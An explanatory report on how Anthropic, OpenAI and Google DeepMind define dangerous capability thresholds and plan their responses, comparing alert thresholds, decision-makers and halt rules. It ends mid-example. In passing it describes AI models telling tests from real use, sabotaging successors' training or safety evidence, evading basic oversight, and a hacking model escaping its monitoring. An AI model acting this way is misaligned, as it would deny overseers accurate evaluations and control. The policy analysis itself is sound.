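# AI companies' written plans for models that approach dangerous capability thresholds, and whether the plans are public

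## What is a dangerous capability threshold, and what is a plan for one?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does about them. Most frameworks are organized around capability thresholds, each of which describes a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless new safeguards are in place. One example is the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The response plan is the part of the framework that specifies who does what when a model approaches or reaches a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

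The documents concern frontier models. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a catalogue of safety practices, defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when more capable ones appear, even if it hasn't changed.

### Why companies have to test for abilities

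Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report* that frontier models learn from data instead of following instructions written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, until its outputs improve. The first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and further rounds of training then refine the result. Nobody writes knowledge of virology into the model or decides to leave it out, so developers can forecast what the model will be able to do, but they have to test it to find out.

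The tests can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly or gave it no tools, or because its safety training makes it refuse a task that it could perform. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. A model may also pass a test only because it memorised similar questions. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) conceded that nobody could truly set an upper limit on what such a model can do. The company therefore counted abilities that someone could bring out with extra work costing less than 1% of the original training, since anyone who stole the weights could do that work too.

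### What makes a capability dangerous

Nearly any useful ability can do some harm. Safety frameworks deal with extreme harm, which Anthropic described in 2023 as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. The last condition is hard to apply because textbooks and search engines already help people who mean harm, so the test is how much the model adds. Anthropic left other companies' language models out of the comparison because otherwise each company could have excused its own dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

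Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies, describes the standard example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Someone with the right training could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a fairly modest budget. Much of the world's protection comes from the fact that few people have this training and very few of them want to use it that way. A model that could replace an expert adviser, answering questions and troubleshooting during the work, would give the same help to anyone with access to it.

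Karnofsky defines a threshold for this worry with rough numbers. He imagines a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice gives that person a substantial chance of success, which he suggests means more than 10%. The ideal test would give the model to a group of determined novices and compare them with a control group, but nobody can run it because it would mean producing and releasing weapons. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in, though these are slow and expensive. Most often they ask the model questions that are easier than the real task.

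If a model does badly on easy questions, even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, it very probably lacks the harder ability. Good results are much weaker evidence that it has the ability, because answering questions about biology is far easier than coaching a novice through months of practical work.

Other thresholds have the same structure. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set one threshold at a model that enables an amateur to mount severe cyberattacks, and another at a model that could speed up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

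### The if-then form and the case for it

An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place". Karnofsky adds that the company will delay release or development if necessary to get the safeguards in place in time. In the weapons example, Y has two parts. The company may release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A company that cannot do this should not release the model, or even keep it.

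Disputes about AI policy often come down to how soon dangerous abilities will arrive, and if-then commitments are attractive because people can accept them without agreeing on this. Painter (2025), policy director of the nonprofit evaluator METR, made this argument in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. He argued that if the sceptics are right, no model reaches the threshold and the costly safeguards are never required. If they are wrong, the company has already worked out what to do. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the same case to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry, but added that the tests have to be accurate enough.

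That proviso matters a great deal. Karnofsky thought that testers would probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability, and that people who see the risk as huge and imminent were unlikely to find the approach cautious enough. Sceptics can object too, because a company that leaves a margin for error will sometimes pay for safeguards against an ability its model lacks. In September 2024 Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to the weapons threshold, so accepting the compromise seemed to require little at the time. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help. By then, some of the disagreement about timing had become a disagreement about how to interpret test results.

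The second argument for the form is that it helps companies plan internally. Painter, whose team advises companies on these policies, observed that executives tend to treat safety and security work as nice to have but not central. Once they write down which safeguards the next model may need, they see that missing safeguards could delay the product, and they hire accordingly. This is the impression of an adviser with a stake in the idea, but Anthropic also reported that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have the next level of safeguards ready in time.

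### Four states that are easy to confuse

A model reported to have "hit" a threshold could be in any of four situations, and the company has to make a different argument for the model's safety in each.

| State | What the company knows | What the case for safety rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approaching | The model has set off an early warning but still falls short of the threshold | The model cannot do it yet |
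| Unable to rule out | Tests no longer show that the model falls short, and do not show that it has the ability | Unsettled, so a cautious company applies the safeguards anyway |
| Crossed | The model has the ability, and the safeguards are missing or too weak | Nothing |
| Crossed, with safeguards | The model has the ability, and the safeguards have held up under testing | The safeguards work |

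To notice the first state, a company needs an alert threshold, a lower level that the model should reach before the dangerous one. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that counts better methods as extra computing power. It aimed for the alert to go off at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger lies at 6 units, the alert lies at 1, and a model that just misses the alert in one test will have grown to just under 4 units by the next, still short of 6. Google DeepMind planned to test after every sixfold increase and wanted at least a sixfold warning, so its minimum margin was exactly one testing interval.

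The figures were targets, not measured distances. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions.

Two Claude models illustrate the difference between approaching a threshold and being unable to rule it out. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need its stricter safeguards, but began preparing them because its next models were increasingly likely to need them. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not determine whether the model had reached the threshold. According to the same report, the rule at the time required the stricter safeguards unless the company had determined that a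 model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so this uncertainty was enough to require them. A rule that required proof of danger would not have required them on the same test results.

The last two states differ only in the safeguards, and OpenAI (2023) built the distinction into its first framework. The company would run the same tests on two versions of a model, one without safeguards and specially tuned for the misuse in question, and one with safeguards. Each version would get a score from "low" to "critical". OpenAI could release a model only if the second score was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower. The first score governed how well the company had to protect the weights, because someone who stole them could run the model without the misuse filters. So a model that scored "high" without safeguards and "medium" with them could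 be released, but its weights would still need the protection required for a "high" score.

### Why the first state and the third need different plans

Anthropic's first policy included a plan for responding when a model set off an alarm. If the security measures for the next safety level were ready, staff would activate them and continue training. If they were not, the company would pause training and check whether the alarm was false. After a false alarm, it would write better tests before resuming training. If the model really was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place.

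If a model had already passed the threshold, the plan required staff to lock down access to the weights at once. The chief executive and the head of information security would meet immediately to decide whether the danger justified deleting the weights. Anthropic would then conduct a post-mortem and revise the policy. If a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies.

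Plans for approaching a threshold differ from plans for having crossed one because the company has more time before the crossing. While a model is only approaching the threshold, stealing or misusing it cannot yet cause the catastrophe the threshold concerns, and a false alarm causes only a delay. The company has time for slow work such as hardening its security, building misuse filters and hiring people to run them. Once a model has crossed without safeguards, one theft may be enough to cause the catastrophe, and nobody can take back stolen weights. The plan then has to specify who can cut off access to the model, including access by the company's own staff, and who decides what happens next. If the company has put off the slow work until this point, it can do little except stop.

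Some preparation for the third state has to happen well before it. Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause training. OpenAI promised safety drills and a fast-track process for emergencies. Google DeepMind's first framework was less specific. The company would write a response plan after a model had triggered the early warning, and if safeguards were not ready, it would either pause further deployment or development or add measures such as more precise tests. All three companies have since rewritten these texts.

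### Where the plans came from

According to Painter, METR worked out the request to companies in early 2023 with advisers including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023 and credited Christiano and METR, then called ARC Evals. METR published its own description a week later. In its view, a good policy would state which abilities are too dangerous to handle with current safeguards, which safeguards would suffice, how the company will test, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can tell that it keeps its commitments. METR expected voluntary promises would not be enough and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

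Governments took up the idea quickly. The UK government published its catalogue in October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It included deliberately low "buffer thresholds" and preparations to pause development or deployment. OpenAI published its framework on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind announced its own on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), four days before a second summit opened in Seoul.

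Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All the signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They were to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they had chosen them, and assign staff and resources to the work. If safeguards could not keep a model's risk below a threshold, they would not develop or deploy it. The companies could withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they were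 still to share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. Signatories had to set out explicit processes for a model that meets or exceeds a threshold, but for a model approaching one, they only had to monitor how close it was.

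## What do the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say will happen near a threshold?

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's first frameworks required testing after a set amount of growth in computing power, so that tests would give warning by a planned margin before a model became dangerous. None of the current frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI specifies such an amount. How much warning a company gets now depends on how often it tests its models and how its staff interpret the results.

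### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It was the fourth revision since the company rewrote the whole policy in February, and three of the four changed the definition of a threshold.

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. One covers known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe. The other covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

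Another threshold concerns misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. A system reaches this threshold when people rely on it heavily and give it wide access to sensitive assets, and when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

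The last of Anthropic's four thresholds is the automation of research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI, though for now the company's tests focus on AI research. None of the four is specifically about cyberattacks, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for them.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do. It also lists the measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

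| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats | Make a similar argument that holds even against well-resourced groups |
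| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its risk reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage of this kind |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment and get outside review of its risk reports | Make a strong argument that covers leading states, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

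The AI Safety Level 3 protections include filters for users' questions and the model's answers, special access for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security controls. At the threshold for new weapons, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least this strong to a wider range of uses. Yet in the industry column it recommends security roughly in line with level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. For known weapons and misaligned systems, Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry standard too, but cannot guarantee it. It makes no such statement about new weapons. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk.

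Anthropic's plan for automated research consists mostly of work it intends to do. It wants to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training data that conflicts with the published principles for its models. It also wants its own testers to become better at getting round its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched the planned security research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Such goals are in a separate public document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says they are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to reach it.

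Anthropic concedes that the threshold for automated research has been hard to define, and it revised the definition in both April and July. The threshold is now crossed if either Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles. To count as a doubling, the pace that Anthropic observes or expects must be twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must point towards still greater acceleration.

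Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a hypothetical ordinary year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a 9-fold increase in effective compute. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If computing power still grew only threefold, the methods would have to become 27 times as efficient in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling the input does not always double progress.

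The July revision also covers the case where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but other factors slow it so that the overall pace stays flat or falls. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it could expect the trend to continue instead of accelerating. This fits its aim of catching the start of dramatic self-improvement, but it also means that AI could do a very large share of the company's research without meeting the doubling test. The threshold would then depend on whether the models could replace the whole research staff.

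Anthropic's policy contains no alert thresholds. The company says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, but has not yet done so. It also says it cannot give much detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start from that determination, not from when staff begin using the model.

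Crossing a threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause training, internal use or release, except in a few scenarios that depend on competitors. The company dropped its earlier promise to pause, though it says it would strongly consider pausing development or deployment to make its models safer. It must carry out the measures its policy lists for Anthropic itself and explain its reasoning. Each risk report must cover whether Anthropic's models have crossed a threshold, how much risk remains after the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Earlier versions of the policy listed the controls required at each level of danger. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models and now prefers to ask for a strong argument, though it admits that developers may disagree about what makes a good one.

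Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide on any development or release plans that follow from it. They then send the report and the staff's comments on it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks from competitors' models.

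### OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat that has no ready precedent.

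In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected laboratory equipment to make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help.

For cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find flaws unknown to a program's makers in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

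The remaining category is AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research.

Before a release that its framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests for these abilities and compares the scores with levels it chose in advance. A score above the chosen level suggests that the model may have reached a threshold, and OpenAI can then carry out deeper studies, such as laboratory experiments or testing by outside experts. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the strongest settings and the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to use the same model.

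The preset scores indicate that a model may already be at a threshold, so they give little advance warning. Two other provisions in OpenAI's framework cover models that are still approaching one. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before formally deciding that the model has crossed it. OpenAI also requires safeguards during development for Critical models and for those it forecasts will become Critical, but the framework does not explain how to make that forecast.

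The main practical difference between OpenAI's two thresholds is when safeguards must be ready. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model, and suitable security while developing it. At Critical, safeguards must also reduce the risk during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

OpenAI requires both security controls and protection against misuse before it releases a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before it uses the model internally on a large scale, since a model that can hack might break out of the systems that contain and monitor it. A model rated High in self-improvement needs only security controls.

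OpenAI originally planned to check whether its safeguards were good enough by repeating the capability tests with the safeguards switched on, but it now considers that method flawed. Staff instead work out how the harm could happen, choose safeguards for each route, and set a measure and a passing score for each safeguard. For example, they might measure how much effort testers need to get past a model's refusals, or how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered way round them. OpenAI has also replaced the safety drills it promised in 2023 with continuous attempts to break its safeguards, though it has kept the fast-track process for urgent risks.

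The framework contains very little about safeguards for Critical models, and its appendix gives examples only for High models. In all three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, noted that OpenAI had not yet done so.

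In 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it developed one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, announced that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and described its safeguards, but OpenAI had not published a revised framework by then. The halt requirement is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI itself decides when it has specified the safeguards well enough, and the framework does not require it to publish the specification or have outsiders check it before development continues.

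OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. Axios reported the same day, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that the work had already begun. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, so its changes are not yet known. OpenAI has a separate document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but still uses the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

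OpenAI has also announced new rules in blog posts. It says automated monitors must now watch all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which a model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. These rules are more specific than the 2025 framework about who does what in an emergency, but the response is triggered by what a model does, not by a test showing that a threshold is near.

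OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says a model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before release. It also says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In its November post, OpenAI said the advisory group "may" review the company's decisions on whether the protections at each stage are sufficient,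 so it is unclear whether the group must review all of them.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026, and it was still the newest version on the company's website in July. The company has five capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels.

Three of Google DeepMind's levels concern misuse. A model reaches the first if it would give people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The second is similar but covers high-impact cyberattacks. The third, for harmful manipulation, covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company calls this level exploratory because research on it is at an early stage.

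The other two levels concern AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Anthropic's replacement test allows the models to cost up to five times as much as the staff, so if cost were the only difference, a model could meet Anthropic's test earlier.

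In April Google DeepMind also added two lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels. Flynn, King and Dragan explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (first published in 2025) that these should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can get round basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control.

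*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how Tracked Capability Levels differ from alert thresholds. An alert threshold only gives warning, whereas a Tracked Capability Level describes an ability that already needs its own risk assessment and safeguards. The researcher welcomed the new levels but noted that the company does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. The definition of stealth also seemed vague to the researcher, who found it unclear which tests would show that a model had reached that level.

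Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. It tests later versions again if they have meaningful new abilities that could undermine the case that they are safe. To check for such abilities, staff compare versions of the model after each major round of later training, using general benchmarks and sometimes shorter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. For AI research abilities, they may also look at how much the model has sped up the company's own work.

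Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that should go off if a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before its next full assessment. They serve the same purpose as the safety margin in its first framework, but without the sixfold figure. The company can test more often or move an alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for the margin.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the Critical Capability Level, bringing in internal and outside experts as needed. They then draw up and carry out a response plan. The plan will usually consist of safeguards, but if the model is still far from that level and its risks remain acceptable, the response may be to change the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, because a threshold that triggers far too early is of little use. But the framework does not require anyone outside the company to check that it triggered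 too early.

Google DeepMind says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, because it cannot always predict what more advanced models will need. A company that left slow work until then could lack adequate protection. Google DeepMind's framework partly addresses this by recommending a security level for each Critical Capability Level in advance. For the three misuse levels, it recommends RAND's security level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends security level 3 for accelerating AI research and level 4 for automating it. The company may still accept weaker security if it judges that adequate.

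Before releasing a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the model has reached either of the levels for AI research, the company also needs a safety case before high-risk internal deployment. These requirements don't apply to further training, so the company can keep developing the model as long as it considers the protection of the model's weights adequate. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified suitable safeguards.

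The framework does not name the people who make these decisions. It refers to an "appropriate governance function" and says the company has assigned responsibilities and has procedures for referring problems upwards. The Centre for the Governance of AI researcher objected that this leaves out who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a release, and what happens when teams disagree. Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans at least identify the officials who make the final decision.

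### Would OpenAI's self-improvement trigger go off in time?

OpenAI accepts either of two signs that a model has reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement. One is that the model causes a full generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and that this pace continues for several months. OpenAI suggests that the faster improvement might take four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

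One objection is that this test would require a halt to development too late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could go through about three generations of models before meeting the test, which would have taken more than a year at the 2024 pace. OpenAI is concerned that new abilities and risks could appear faster than it can identify and control them, and much of that could already have happened by then. A threefold or fourfold acceleration would not meet the test, however long it lasted.

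OpenAI also treats the threshold as crossed if it has a "superhuman research-scientist agent". This second sign is meant to come earlier, since OpenAI could identify such an agent before seeing any acceleration. In principle, this answers much of the objection. But the framework does not define "superhuman" or describe a test for it, so staff could easily disagree about whether a particular model qualified.

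The High threshold for self-improvement should provide another warning. OpenAI says that by the time it reaches High, it will need to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that a Critical model would require, but the framework specifically requires only better security at High. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, found the description of High alarming in itself and noted that it counts the cumulative help that researchers receive. It also raised the concern that a model might move quickly from High to Critical in cybersecurity. If that also happened with self-improvement, OpenAI would have little time to prepare the remaining safeguards.

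OpenAI's forecasts could also help, because models it expects to become Critical need extra safeguards during development. The objection is therefore strong against the fivefold test but weaker against the framework as a whole. Whether OpenAI acts in time will depend mostly on how it judges whether a model is a superhuman agent and how it assesses its own forecasts, and the framework gives little guidance on either.

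Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's tests differ from OpenAI's but aren't clearly better. Anthropic's requires only that the pace of progress double, and the company can either observe or expect the doubling. Three months at double speed would bring about six months of ordinary progress, while three months at OpenAI's fivefold speed would bring about fifteen. Anthropic's test should be met earlier, though the comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines. Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no number, and a model reaches it only after progress has already become substantially faster.

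Critics can also object that OpenAI applies the test to itself. Outsiders can see when it releases models, but not how long the research took or how much of it a model did. OpenAI also decides what counts as a generation of improvement. Its leadership makes the final decision, which the board can overrule, even though crossing the threshold would stop the development of its most advanced model. Outside organisations may test the model only if OpenAI considers this necessary and feasible.

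Google DeepMind offers a partial defence of relying on internal evidence. For most dangers, testers have to allow for outsiders who put more effort than the company did into bringing out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own rate of progress is useful evidence of what its models can do. This is a good reason to use the company's records, but an independent evaluator could examine the same records. Anthropic's plan includes outside review of its risk reports once Anthropic itself has concluded that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research.

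### The three plans compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025, with a rewrite under way | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Known chemical or biological weapons; new ones; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Five Critical Capability Levels, covering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and faster or automated AI research; two lower Tracked Capability Levels |
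| How the company detects that one is near | Risk reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models; no alert thresholds | Automated tests with preset scores, deeper studies and forecasts | Early warning tests and alert thresholds |
| Test for automated AI research | Models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or the pace of progress doubles | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Progress substantially faster than in the past, or models that can do any AI research team's work at similar cost |
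| Required action | Carry out the company's own measures and justify the remaining risk in a risk report | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | A response plan after an alert; a safety case before release at a Critical Capability Level, and before high-risk internal deployment for AI research |
| Effect on further training | No general duty to pause training | Development halts at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Training may continue if the company considers its security adequate |
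| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

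## What should a plan specify, and how do the published ones measure up?

The three leading plans have different gaps. Anthropic's has no alert thresholds, Google DeepMind's does not name the people who decide, and OpenAI's does not explain how to forecast that a model will become Critical. To see which gaps matter, imagine the day an alert goes off. A new model is halfway through training, employees already use an early version of it for their own work, and the company has promised customers a release next quarter. Then a capability evaluation comes back above the alert threshold. The company can respond quickly and predictably if its plan already contains:

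1. a capability threshold that someone can test for
2. an alert threshold below it
3. a testing schedule
4. the name or post of the person who decides
5. actions chosen in advance for training, for internal use and for release
6. a default that applies if the safeguards are not ready in time
7. conditions for resuming whatever the company has stopped
8. a list of who must hear about it, and how soon
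9. a rule for amending the plan

The amendment rule is there because a plan that the company can rewrite the same afternoon does not bind it to anything.

### A threshold that someone can test for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares several ways a company could define its threshold in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Computing power is the easiest to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. The most direct measure is risk, meaning the likelihood and size of a harm. Aviation regulators can limit catastrophic failures per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record, so most use capability thresholds as a compromise.

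A capability threshold defines when staff should act, but not when they have done enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a second threshold, which applies once the company has added safeguards and determines whether it can release the model or train it further. Without this second threshold, a company that stops has no agreed point at which to start again.

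Experts seem to care more about whether outsiders can verify a threshold than about whether it is numerical. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 of the 379 experts they invited from government, business, academia and civil society. The survey, held in autumn 2024, asked them to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that external actors should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average rating, 1.56. The statement that thresholds should be numerical averaged 0.62, and about a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it. The researchers acknowledge that asking people which thresholds they prefer may have suggested that thresholds are a good idea.

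Thresholds that outsiders can verify are hard to write. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample plan based mainly on a draft of the European Union's code of practice, sets one threshold at a model whose guidance "significantly increases" a non-expert's chance of success with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. The death toll is a number, but two testers could easily disagree about what counts as "significantly". METR also warns that scores on public benchmarks do not clearly show how much real harm a model could do. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly describes setting and evaluating thresholds for cyberattacks as challenging.

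METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers a partial solution, which is for companies to publish two sets of scores for each threshold. If a model scores below the lower set, the company is confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The higher set is the company's best estimate of how a model with the ability would score. A model that scores between the two might have the ability, and the company has to treat it as if it does unless there is reasonably strong evidence that it doesn't. METR wrote this template for companies behind the frontier and warns that the leading ones would need something more detailed.

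### How far below the threshold should the alert sit?

The alert has to come early enough for the company to finish preparing before the model reaches the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that addressing the risks covered by safety frameworks may take significant resources and lead time, so a company that waits until the threshold to start preparing may be too late.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of work for a skilled person, and sets the capability threshold at 64 hours. The company needs six months to build its safeguards and tests its models every two months. The length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months.

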